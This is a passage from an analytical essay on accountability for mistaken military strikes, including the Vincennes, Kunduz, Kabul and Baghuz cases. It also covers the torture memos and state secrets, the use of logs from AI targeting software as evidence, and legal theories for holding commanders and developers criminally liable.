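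The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike, but no violation of the law. He left any discipline to commanders. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike. McKenzie and another general recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed in December 2021.

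Israel's army acted much faster after 1 April 2024, when its drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the army, but the officers running the attack had not received this information and believed the cars carried Hamas gunmen. The army completed an internal inquiry in four days and called the strike a grave mistake that went against its standard procedures. It dismissed the brigade's fire coordinator, a major, and its chief of staff, a reserve colonel, from their posts. It also formally reprimanded three commanders above them, up to the general in charge of the southern front, and passed the findings to its chief lawyer, who decides on criminal charges.

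### Who paid, by rank

The table includes only consequences that governments announced or official reviews describe.

| Rank | No sanction | Administrative | Removed from post | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews, pilots and controllers | *Vincennes*, Hawija, Kabul, Gaza | Black Hawks: letters, later three-year bans; Kunduz: letters, counselling, retraining | None | Black Hawks: one trial (acquittal), other charges dropped |
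| Officers directing the attack | *Vincennes* (a censure withdrawn), Hawija, Kabul | Gaza: one reprimand | Gaza: two; Kunduz: one, of disputed rank | None |
| Generals | *Vincennes*, Hawija, Kabul | Black Hawks: one admonition; Gaza: two reprimands; Kunduz: one, of uncertain kind | Black Hawks: one, moved to a post without a command | None |
| Ministers and defence secretaries | All six | None | None | None |

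No court convicted anyone for these mistaken attacks, but in half of the cases somebody's career suffered. Hardly anyone faced more than a disciplinary letter, the loss of a post or a few years away from flying.

### Does blame fall on the lowest operator?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She calls that operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the people who designed it. Jackson and Spitler, in *The Future of AI in Warfare*, fear this outcome for Minab, where the United States could call the strike a human error and consider the matter closed.

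The *Vincennes* case fits best, at least at first. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors, not on Aegis. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed". Yet the large screens that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe himself recommended looking at ways to show whether a plane was climbing or descending. Officials thus treated the sailors' error as the cause, even though the design had made the decisive fact hard to see, and treated the design only as something that might be improved. Even so, nobody punished the sailors. Crist censured only one officer, a senior adviser to the captain who ranked well above the sailors who had made the first errors.

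The Black Hawk case partly fits the crumple zone pattern. The only person to stand trial was a mid-ranking officer on the radar plane, who had not fired at anyone, but the task force commander also lost his command. In Gaza, the officers who directed the attack and their superiors were penalized, and the army announced no penalties for the drone operators. At Kunduz, those penalized ranged from the crew to a general. In Kabul, nobody was sanctioned, so there was no crumple zone. The Hawija detachment commander nearly became one, because he was publicly criticized for most of 2025 over a tick on a form before an inquiry cleared him.

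Elish's idea therefore predicts public blame better than it predicts formal punishment. The six cases are a limited test, however, because she was writing about highly automated systems and only the *Vincennes* really involved one. The Patriot crews relied on even more automation, and they too went unpunished. When penalties came, they tended to fall on officers in the middle of the chain of command, who were senior enough to have made a decision and junior enough to have superiors who could discipline them.

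Equipment faults explain very little of the harm in these cases. The closest to an unforeseeable fault occurred when the Black Hawks were shot down. The F-15s sent a secure electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and no one has worked out why the helicopters' reply did not register properly. An undetected fault of this kind would partly excuse the pilots, but they also had the AWACS crew to ask and time for a second pass, which the wingman later said they should have made.

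### The cases nobody investigated

These six attacks are known because people outside the armed forces kept asking about them, or because the dead included the military's own people. Dutch journalists needed four years to establish who had bombed Hawija. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until reporters traced Ahmadi's movements that day. Journalists also uncovered a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria.

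Most strikes never get this attention. The inquiry that cleared the Dutch commander reviewed all 500-plus after-action forms from the mission's first period and found suspected civilian casualties recorded on only one. The Intercept (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper told senators in May 2026 of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions used in the Iran war. CENTCOM's team for such cases had shrunk from ten people to one, and an official said hundreds of Iranian cases were waiting.

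We therefore can't estimate from the six cases how often armed forces punish mistakes. The cases probably make punishment look more common than it is, because an attack that nobody investigates leads to no sanctions. But some commanders may discipline people quietly for less famous errors, which would bias the sample the other way. The cases do show how institutions behave once the facts are public and someone is demanding an answer.

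### What separated the cases that ended in sanctions

All six cases became notorious, so publicity does not distinguish them, but it may affect when officials act. The Air Force toughened its penalties within a week of a hearing at which the victims' families raised their concerns, and Israel finished its inquiry in four days while several allied governments demanded an explanation.

Who the victims were seems to matter more. The Black Hawks carried American and allied personnel and their Kurdish partners, and most of those who died in the World Central Kitchen cars were citizens of countries friendly to Israel. Hennis resigned as Dutch defence minister in 2017 over a mortar accident in Mali that killed two Dutch soldiers, not over the deaths in Hawija. Kunduz complicates this pattern because the dead there were Afghans. It may have helped that a famous international charity spoke for them,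 but Ahmadi's American employer also spoke up for him, and it made no difference to the outcome.

A breach of orders fits the pattern of sanctions in the six cases better. Investigators found broken rules or procedures in all three cases that led to sanctions. In the other three, officials concluded that the attack had been lawful or that the people involved had acted reasonably. The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 is a counterexample, because it went unpunished despite a reported breach of launch procedures. The explanation may also be circular, because the armed forces decide whether a rule was broken, and they may look harder for a breach when they already expect to have to punish someone. There are too few cases to tell whether breaches led to punishment or the expectation of punishment led investigators to find breaches.

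If officers are punished for breaking rules, an officer in an approval chain is less likely to be punished for following a bad procedure than for ignoring a good one. The Dutch commander's defence was largely that he had filled in his form as everyone else did. This was a fair defence for him, but it leaves open who decided that a form about suspicions should record only confirmed observations.

### Injustice or honest error?

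In several of these cases the lack of punishment looks right. The pilots over Hawija could not have known how much explosive was in the factory. Rogers was in a gun battle and had under five minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat, and his crew confidently told him that a fighter was diving at him. Prosecuting him might have satisfied the families, but it would have punished him for believing his crew. My Lai was a different kind of wrong, because soldiers there shot people they could see were unarmed.

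The leniency in other cases is harder to defend. At Kunduz, the military found that its own people had broken the law of armed conflict, yet commanders sent nobody to a court that could have judged how careless they had been. An honest belief can still be negligent, and the strike team in Kabul had hours to question what it thought it was seeing. Said's finding that no law was broken answers whether a crime was committed, but not whether the people who ran such a process should have kept their posts.

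The decisions made furthest from the attacks received the least scrutiny of this kind. One was to send Dutch aircraft to war without the staff to check a target, a problem on which the ministry had already written guidance in late 2014. Another was to turn down the request for an F-15 pilot on the task force's staff. Neither decision was made under fire, and both left time for advice and reconsideration, yet nobody was held to account for them. Investigators more often asked whether the people closest to an attack had made an excusable mistake, and stopped once they concluded that it was excusable, so the inquiries do not support the claim that no one was to blame.

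## Whether secrecy and paperwork shield officials or expose them

Inquiries into mistaken attacks depend on the records that officials wrote, kept and released. Records of who approved what should help investigators, but officials have also protected themselves by obtaining written permission for acts that might be crimes, withholding embarrassing reports as secret, and filing evidence of a possible crime without acting on it.

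### The interrogation memos

In March 2002 American and Pakistani agents captured Abu Zubaydah, who the CIA believed was a leader of al-Qaeda. The CIA wanted to waterboard him, pouring water over a cloth on his face until he felt he was drowning. Torture was a crime under US law, so the agency asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the rest of the government, whether the plan was legal.

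On 1 August 2002 the head of that office, Jay Bybee, signed two memos that his deputy John Yoo had largely written. Under the first, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The second approved ten techniques for use on Zubaydah, including waterboarding. CIA interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

The second memo relied on facts the CIA supplied, including that its interrogators were certain Zubaydah was withholding information. It warned that the advice might not apply if the facts were different. Bybee and Yoo were thus in a position like that of the military lawyer in the bakery case, who reviews a folder someone else has compiled. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information.

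The first memo leaked in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. Congress then passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which protects interrogators who used an officially authorised practice without knowing it was unlawful, if a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in deciding what such a person would have known. In 2006 Congress extended the defence back to September 2001. Calley's jury applied almost the same test after My Lai. But an interrogator with a signed Justice Department opinion has a far better claim to have thought the act lawful than a soldier ordered to shoot captive children.

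This defence has merit because it would be unfair for a government to tell its officers that something is legal and then prosecute them for doing it. Officers who expected that would also stop asking for legal advice. But the defence assumes that the lawyers gave honest advice. In 2009 the Justice Department's ethics office found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted recklessly. A senior department official overruled the office in January 2010, finding only poor judgment, and neither man faced discipline. The interrogators could therefore defend themselves by citing the lawyers' advice, and the lawyers could cite the facts the CIA had given them.

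Attorney General Eric Holder announced in 2009 that he would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the legal advice in the memos. He asked prosecutor John Durham to examine whether others had gone beyond it. Durham looked at the treatment of 101 detainees and recommended full criminal investigations into two deaths in custody. Holder closed both investigations in August 2012 without charges, saying the admissible evidence would not be enough for a conviction. Because Holder had ruled out prosecuting people who followed the memos, the inquiry never tested whether the memos should have protected them. A jury did convict one CIA contractor, David Passaro, in 2006 for beating an Afghan prisoner who later died, but no memo had approved what he did.

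The memos are the clearest case of official approval removing responsibility, but the approval removed only criminal liability, and only because Congress and the attorney general chose to give it that effect. The memos also exposed the people who wrote them, because the ethics office had a text to criticise and a signature to trace, which it would not have had if the advice had been oral.

The same legal office has since approved US attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs from Venezuela. The attacks had killed 87 people by the time Just Security published *The International Law Obligation to Investigate the Boat Strikes*. The article's three responses to that approval apply equally to the memos: declaring an act lawful does not make it so, the state must still investigate a potentially unlawful killing, and a legal opinion carries less weight if the lawyers took the president's factual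 claims as given.

### An air-crash report the judges never read

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Six of the nine crew members and three of the four civilian observers died. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, even for the trial judge to read in private, so the judge treated negligence as proved and awarded damages.

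The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), also without seeing the report. The justices ruled that if there is a "reasonable danger" that evidence would reveal military secrets, a judge should accept the claim of secrecy and not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. They saw such a danger here because the plane had been testing secret equipment. They also thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the three surviving crew members, who could have explained the crash without revealing anything secret. The widows later settled for 75% of the original award.

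This ruling set the terms of the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of a civil case. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) explains how it works. The head of the department that controls the information must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether the claim is valid, and examines it more closely when the other side badly needs the evidence, which sometimes means reading the file in private. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out however much the other side needs it. The judge may let the case continue without it or dismiss the case.

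The government can also claim the privilege in a lawsuit between private parties. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, their families sued the contractors responsible for its antimissile system, but the government invoked the privilege to block them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. Families who sue the maker of targeting software could face the same obstacle. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government has already used the privilege to end a patent and copyright suit over software that identifies objects.

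### Did the report contain secrets?

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the Waycross crash. In 1996 the Air Force opened its accident reports from before 1956 to the public, and in 2000 Loether bought a copy of the report on the crash online for $63. According to the Los Angeles Times, it showed that maintenance supervisors had not followed technical orders or installed heat shields to reduce the danger of engine fires. Loether found nothing in it about her father's project apart from a mention of removing secret equipment from the wreck.

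The families went back to court and accused the Air Force of deceiving the Supreme Court. The Third Circuit ruled against them in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The Air Force secretary had sworn that the report would reveal information about "its operation or performance", and the court thought "its" could mean the whole bomber, not just the electronic equipment. The widows had read the phrase that way too in their original Supreme Court brief. In a footnote, the judges listed details that might have interested a Soviet spy, such as the name of the electronics squadron and the project's need for a plane that could fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

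The Third Circuit found that the families had not proved a lie, but its ruling does not settle whether the report needed to stay secret. The Supreme Court had worried about the electronic equipment, while the Third Circuit upheld the secrecy claim by stretching it to cover the aircraft. An official could have blacked out the squadron's name and the altitude and still given the widows the findings about the heat shields. A better argument for secrecy is that an enemy could have used news of a fire hazard in an important bomber. But someone had to weigh that risk against the widows' claim, and the only people who had read the report worked for the organisation the widows were suing.

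According to the Federation of American Scientists, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court would have done better to let the widows' award stand or have a judge read the report in private. Testimony from the surviving crew would also have been a weaker substitute for the report than the justices supposed, since the crew may not have known what the plane's maintenance supervisors had neglected.

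### The Baghuz strike

By March 2019 US-backed Syrian forces had trapped the last Islamic State fighters, with thousands of women and children, in a camp near Baghuz in eastern Syria. On 18 March a secret American special operations unit, Task Force 9, called in an air strike there. A jet dropped a 500-pound bomb and then two 2,000-pound bombs. Staff at an American air base in Qatar were watching the camp through a high-definition drone camera and had not known the strike was coming. One of them typed in a chat log, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

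The Irish Times' *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, ordered the crews to preserve their video and told his superiors that the strike might be a war crime, which regulations required them to investigate. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and found the strike lawful. Korsak then went to the Air Force's criminal investigators. A major replied that they typically looked into civilian deaths only when there was a risk of media attention, local outcry or sensitive images getting out.

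In August 2019 Korsak complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, obtained two copies of the task force's casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that a violation of the law of war may have taken place. The other copy, from Central Command, did not include that opinion. In January 2020 Tate's team leader drafted a memo alerting the authorities. It needed only a deputy inspector general's signature, but according to Tate, the deputy did not sign it. Every mention of Baghuz disappeared from the team's wider report on civilian casualties while other officials were editing and approving it. Tate says the office forced him out that October.

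Central Command publicly acknowledged the strike only in November 2021, after The New York Times had sent it the findings. The command said 80 people had died, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that the status of the other 60 was unclear. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then appointed General Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett's 20-person team examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video.

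The U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022) gives Garrett's conclusions. Islamic State had attacked that morning, the Syrian forces had asked for help, and the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the area. Garrett concluded that the commander had relied on inaccurate information "through no fault of his own" and had broken no law. Garrett also found missed deadlines at several levels and unfinished paperwork, which kept the strike out of reports to Congress, but no intent to conceal anything. He considered Korsak's complaint unsubstantiated.

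Baldor (2022) reported in *Pentagon review says troops didn't violate law in Syria airstrike* that nobody was disciplined. Garrett counted 52 dead fighters, one of them a child, and four dead civilians. Human Rights Watch objected in *US* (2022) that the Pentagon had published nothing to support this count and had apparently treated every adult man as a fighter. The group also saw no sign that Garrett's team had spoken to anyone outside the US military.

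Garrett may be right about the ground commander, who was using a poorer camera and, according to Central Command, didn't know a better one was overhead. His finding about concealment is harder to accept on trust. If Tate is right about the two copies, somebody removed a legal opinion from an official document, and the public summary does not mention this. The full review is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether Garrett explained the difference between the copies or never looked into it.

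### The case for secrecy

Some secrets protect people. A targeting file may identify an informant, reveal what a drone's sensors can see, or name a crew member whom the victims' relatives might want to kill. Intelligence agencies also worry that an enemy can combine harmless-looking details into something useful, which is called the mosaic theory. This concern is reasonable, but it can justify withholding almost anything, because a judge can rarely be sure that a detail is useless to an enemy. The government has claimed the state secrets privilege over the insurance records of a mail truck, and over an FBI file on a sixth-grade boy who received a lot of foreign mail because he was writing an encyclopedia for school.

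Safety investigators also want confidentiality because a mechanic who forgot a part is more likely to admit it if the admission cannot lead to a court-martial, and the admission may save other crews. In *Reynolds* the Air Force claimed that releasing the report would harm "flying safety" as well as national security. The US Air Force now often runs two investigations after a serious crash. Investigators in one promise witnesses confidentiality and look for ways to prevent another accident, while those in the other gather evidence separately and publish a report. The victims' families can then learn that a heat shield was missing while the mechanic's statement stays confidential.

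Even a secret record can be useful later. The prosecutors at Nuremberg built much of their case on the German government's own files. A lawsuit helped the journalist Azmat Khan get more than 5,400 pages of Pentagon records on civilian casualties, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Reporters Committee FOIA litigation fuels Pulitzer Prize-winning New York Times investigation*). Pentagon files on the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi also undermined the official account of an attack on a van. The military had said that the men showed hostility by failing to stop, but the files revealed that troops had fired warning shots only seconds before the air strikes, NPR (2023) reported.

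The CIA evidently understood that records could expose its officials. In 2005 it destroyed 92 videotapes, some of which showed Zubaydah's interrogation. Durham also investigated the destruction, and nobody faced charges for it.

### Traceability is not accountability

Software could make records of military decisions much more detailed. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for that result. Filler argues that an audit trail "does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but supplies evidence for holding the commander to account. Filler also thinks AI could improve on current records, because people under stress have never been good at explaining their decisions.

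The Baghuz case supports the distinction between having evidence and acting on it. Investigators had video, a chat log, a strike log and a legal warning from the same day, which is more than most inquiries get. But they had no superior willing to act on this evidence, and better software would not have solved that problem.

The bakery case shows what an AI system's log could add. Suppose the targeting software records everything an analyst does on screen:

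| What the log records | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The newest photograph in the folder dates from 2019 | The system offered no recent picture | Whether the analyst asked a colleague for one by telephone |
| The analyst approved the target after nine seconds | The analyst did not study the folder then | Whether the analyst had studied it the day before |
| The folder stayed open for 12 minutes | There was time for a check | Whether the analyst read it or was away from the desk |
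| A warning about old data appeared, and the analyst closed it | The analyst had a chance to notice the problem | Whether a superior had told staff to ignore such warnings |
| The analyst selected "intelligence current" from a menu | What the analyst declared | Whether the analyst believed it |

The log is better evidence that a check did not happen than that one did. It also can't show why the analyst agreed with the software. A box for typing reasons would help a little, but people in a hurry would soon paste the same sentence into every file. If the software includes a language model that explains its recommendations, the log will preserve those explanations too, but they can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

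Logs may provide more evidence about superiors than about individual analysts. One nine-second approval might have an innocent explanation, but if 40 analysts approve nearly every target in nine seconds for a month, the most likely explanation is the pace their commander set, and the commander could have seen the pattern in the same data. The log would show who set that pace only if it also recorded decisions made outside the software, such as how many targets to demand each day. For this reason, Filler wants every accepted risk and operational shortcut to be traceable to a named person.

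A tamper-resistant log would stop someone from quietly deleting a legal opinion, as may have happened to the casualty report, but it would also preserve an invented justification. Korsak alleged that the task force had added details to its strike log to make the attack look like self-defence. According to an Air Force officer who reviewed its strikes, the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of them by late 2018, which let it skip much of the normal review.

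### How to tell protection from self-protection

An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 prohibits classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Violations are hard to prove because the evidence is usually in the classified document.

Secrecy is much more likely to protect an official when it keeps evidence from the official's own overseers than when it keeps evidence only from the public. Hiding a drone's capabilities from Islamic State is a good reason to withhold video from the public, but it doesn't explain why a warning about a possible war crime would not reach the defense secretary, who is cleared to read it. Tate found no sign that the secretary, the Joint Chiefs or criminal investigators had received the notice that regulations required. Withholding the Minab report is also much more likely to protect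 officials if the report is kept from members of Congress who are cleared to read it.

An agency that publishes its findings but blacks out names and technical details is probably protecting those details. If it withholds everything, or releases only a summary that clears its own people, a judge with access to the file should ask why a redacted version would be dangerous. Judges can already read such files in private, but they don't have to, and US law leaves unclear what they may do next. An appeals court had allowed a suit over FBI surveillance of Muslims to continue although some of the evidence was privileged. The government argued that judges must exclude such evidence rather than use it to decide the case. In April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision without settling the question, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling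 in State-Secrets Case* (2026).

A judge's ruling can also be kept secret. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026), Laperruque accuses the Trump administration of illegally hiding a court's criticism of its surveillance. A right to have a judge read the file is therefore more useful if the judge must publish at least the conclusion.

When a declassification deadline forces a document's release, anyone can compare the reasons officials gave for secrecy with what the document contains. The families learned about the heat shields this way. But deadlines have exceptions. A federal appeals court has let the National Security Agency keep withholding a nearly 60-year-old report on Israeli forces' 1967 attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*.

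The length of the declassification deadline also affects whether officials can be prosecuted. Under the 2009 order, officials must normally declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, while military prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge such as dereliction of duty. If the file on a strike stays closed for 25 years, its release can still correct the history of the strike, but the time limit for court-martialing a careless reviewer will usually have passed about 20 years earlier.

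## Proposals to hold individuals responsible

A prosecutor with complete evidence about a mistaken strike still needs an offence that fits what somebody did. Most war crimes require something close to intent, but an official who approves the wrong target is usually careless at worst. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed ways to deal with this mismatch, from extending existing crimes to having a senior officer accept the blame in advance.

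### What a war-crimes conviction needs

By default, the International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict people only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means being aware that a fact exists or that a result will follow. On the usual reading, suspecting that something might happen is not enough.

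Each crime also has its own elements, and *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (Corn, 2024) sets out those that apply to attacks. To convict someone of attacking civilians, a prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack at civilians and intended them to be its target. An officer who sincerely believed that the bakery was an ammunition store lacked that intent. A separate crime covers attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, but the accused must have known beforehand that the harm would be clearly excessive. In the bakery case, the official estimate left out everyone inside, so an officer who relied on it may not have known this.

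Neither crime requires a death, so a commander who knowingly orders a strike on a full school is guilty even if the missile misses. Killing 150 people is neither crime if the commander reasonably expected to hit an empty depot. Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, defends this rule because commanders never have complete information, so the law can demand reasonable decisions but not correct ones. Corn also argues that judging attacks by their results would give an enemy more reason to hide among civilians. Under this rule, pictures of a ruined school are grounds for suspicion, but guilt depends on what the commander had seen and which alternatives were available, and armed forces usually keep that evidence secret.

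The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not make it a crime to fail to check a target, which would be the obvious charge for Minab. Rona (2026), who worked for the Red Cross on the court's detailed definitions of crimes, explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that the drafters chose to leave this crime out because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. Rona thinks the strike almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions, which binds the United States, but doubts that breaking this duty is in itself an international crime. The ICC could not try the case anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

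### Whether recklessness is enough

Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness should be enough for a war crime. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, counts reckless violations as wilful. In 2003 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town at high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, without wanting any of them to die. In April 2026 more than 100 US-based experts on international law wrote that the attack on the school in Minab could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

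Orenstein (2026), the retired Army lawyer who wrote Just Security's analysis of Minab, reads the Rome Statute more narrowly and concludes that even gross negligence does not meet its standard. The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different courts. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied the word "wilful" from an earlier treaty, while ICC judges start from intent and knowledge. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

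For a reviewer in the bakery case, the choice between these standards would matter in one situation, when the reviewer noticed a serious risk and ignored it:

| What the reviewer did | War crime under the ICC's default rule? | War crime if recklessness counts? | Dereliction of duty under US military law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a bakery and approved the strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a warning that the entry was probably wrong and approved anyway | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
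| Never looked at the date, though a careful reviewer would have | No | No | Yes, if checking was part of the job |
| Ordered a new photograph, which was misleading | No | No | No |

According to Lawfare's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the UN mission that investigated the Minab strike called it an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than the one in a criminal trial. A court would also have to find that a particular person was reckless, rather than a country.

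The word "indiscriminate" is contested too. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) accepts that the war was illegal but rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes. Rona had pointed out in March that lawyers normally use the word for attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, but the missiles at Minab apparently hit exactly where the planners aimed them.

Bo, who answered Heller on human and machine errors, takes a harder line in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of a guilty mind. Bo considers the failure in the Minab strike so plain, and the result so foreseeable, that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. That inference is too quick, because although people are more likely to notice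 an obvious risk, officers who trusted the database may not have noticed it.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander who neither ordered nor wanted a crime. If a platoon shoots its prisoners, for example, the prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the platoon, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish what it did. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew or should have known that the soldiers were committing such crimes or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them or have them punished.

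"Should have known" is a test of negligence, which is much easier to prove than intent. The Rome Statute makes it harder to convict civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Orenstein applies this civilian test to the military commanders at Minab, which makes the case against them look weaker than it is.

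Even under the right test, command responsibility applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officer who developed the target made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for and the prosecution fails, however carelessly the commander ran the process. The same obstacle arises with software, which cannot commit a crime, as Human Rights Watch argued about autonomous weapons.

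### Treating software as a subordinate

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to ensure the software is designed and tested to comply with the law of war. The duty to prevent crimes would require the commander to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Punishment would fall on the people behind the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders, since each has authority over part of the system. A developer who trained a model on biased images could be liable for a wrongful strike years later.

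Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no agency or intent, so calling it a digital subordinate does not mean it has committed a crime that someone should have prevented. Developers also lack effective control in the ordinary sense, because a programmer at a supplier cannot cancel a strike or discipline the officer who ordered it. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would object that treating software as a soldier does this.

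Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel who helped arm the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. The judges found him an accessory because he had contributed significantly to the fighters' crimes and knew that such crimes were likely. Under their proposal, a commander who deploys software with a known risk of unlawful harm would likewise be an accessory to the harm that follows. But unlike Katanga's fighters, software that mistakes a farmer for a fighter has no criminal purpose that a commander could knowingly assist.

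The proposal is more persuasive when a system has a known error rate and commanders use it on a large scale. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender, the Israeli software, was wrong about up to 10% of the people it marked. Israel denies that it used AI to identify militants. If that error rate applied to all 37,000 reported names, up to 3,700 people were listed by mistake. A commander who approved attacks on everyone listed could not know which names were wrong but could be almost certain that some were, which is closer to knowledge than to taking a risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that human reviewers had not removed the wrong names, and that attacking people while knowing this counts as intending to attack civilians. Neither step requires treating the software as anyone's subordinate.

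Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have proposed strict liability, which would make people guilty regardless of what they knew or intended. They draw on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal under which members of a joint criminal plan are responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the crime to be foreseeable, that a Cambodian war-crimes court refused to apply it, and that the ICC has never applied it.

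### A crime of careless attack

Legislators could avoid these difficulties by making it a crime to omit precautions. Corn regrets that the Rome Statute has no such offence, and says a prosecutor would have to prove either that the accused knew a precaution was feasible and skipped it, or that they skipped it through recklessness or gross negligence, depending on how strict the law was. The prosecutor would not have to prove a subordinate's guilt or an intention to hit civilians.

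An offence like this could also cover the reckless use of autonomous weapons. In the earlier example, a commander's drones sometimes mistake tractors for tanks. The commander does not want to kill farmers and cannot be sure that any will die, but a court could ask whether the commander could feasibly have kept the drones away from farms.

The main difficulty is vagueness, which worried the drafters of the Rome Statute. What is feasible depends on the time, staff and aircraft available. A narrower offence would be easier to apply. For example, a law could punish an officer who approves a planned strike on a building without a recent image of it, unless the officer records a good reason.

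Rona believes American law already punishes a failure to take precautions. The War Crimes Act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, and Rona thinks a school can count as one. Because the act allows the death penalty when victims die, there would be no time limit on prosecution, so a future administration could bring charges. The argument is uncertain, since the 1907 list does not mention schools and the rule applies only "as far as possible". Orenstein reads the act as a law about murder, mutilation and the intentional infliction of serious injury, with an exception for collateral damage.

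### Dereliction of duty

Orenstein thinks the most realistic charge for Minab is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code. The charge covers negligent as well as deliberate failures, so it can apply even if the accused did not mean to hit a school.

Other offences in the code are poorly suited to targeting errors. The code lists no specific war crimes, so military prosecutors normally charge general offences such as murder. Kumar quotes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who usually doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, as comparing murder or manslaughter charges for such errors to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

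The threshold for a charge of neglecting a duty is low, but a conviction hardly reflects the deaths of the 156 people. The charge also applies only if someone had the duty. If a command was so poorly organised that it never made anyone responsible for checking the age of its photographs, none of its staff could be convicted of failing to check.

Time limits on prosecution are also a problem. Under the usual five-year limit, a prosecutor has until early 2031 to charge an officer over the approval of the Minab strike. A reviewer who carelessly kept the school on the target list in 2020 can probably no longer be charged, although that mistake did no visible harm until 2026.

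### Accepting blame in advance

Armed forces could name a responsible person before a strike, since prosecutors may struggle to find someone with a clear duty afterward. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior officer or politician agree to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including acts that nobody could have predicted. Matthias and Sparrow could not find a link between a person and the harm, and this agreement is meant to supply one. Asking for it would also be a useful test, because a weapon probably should not be used if no informed general will accept responsibility for it.

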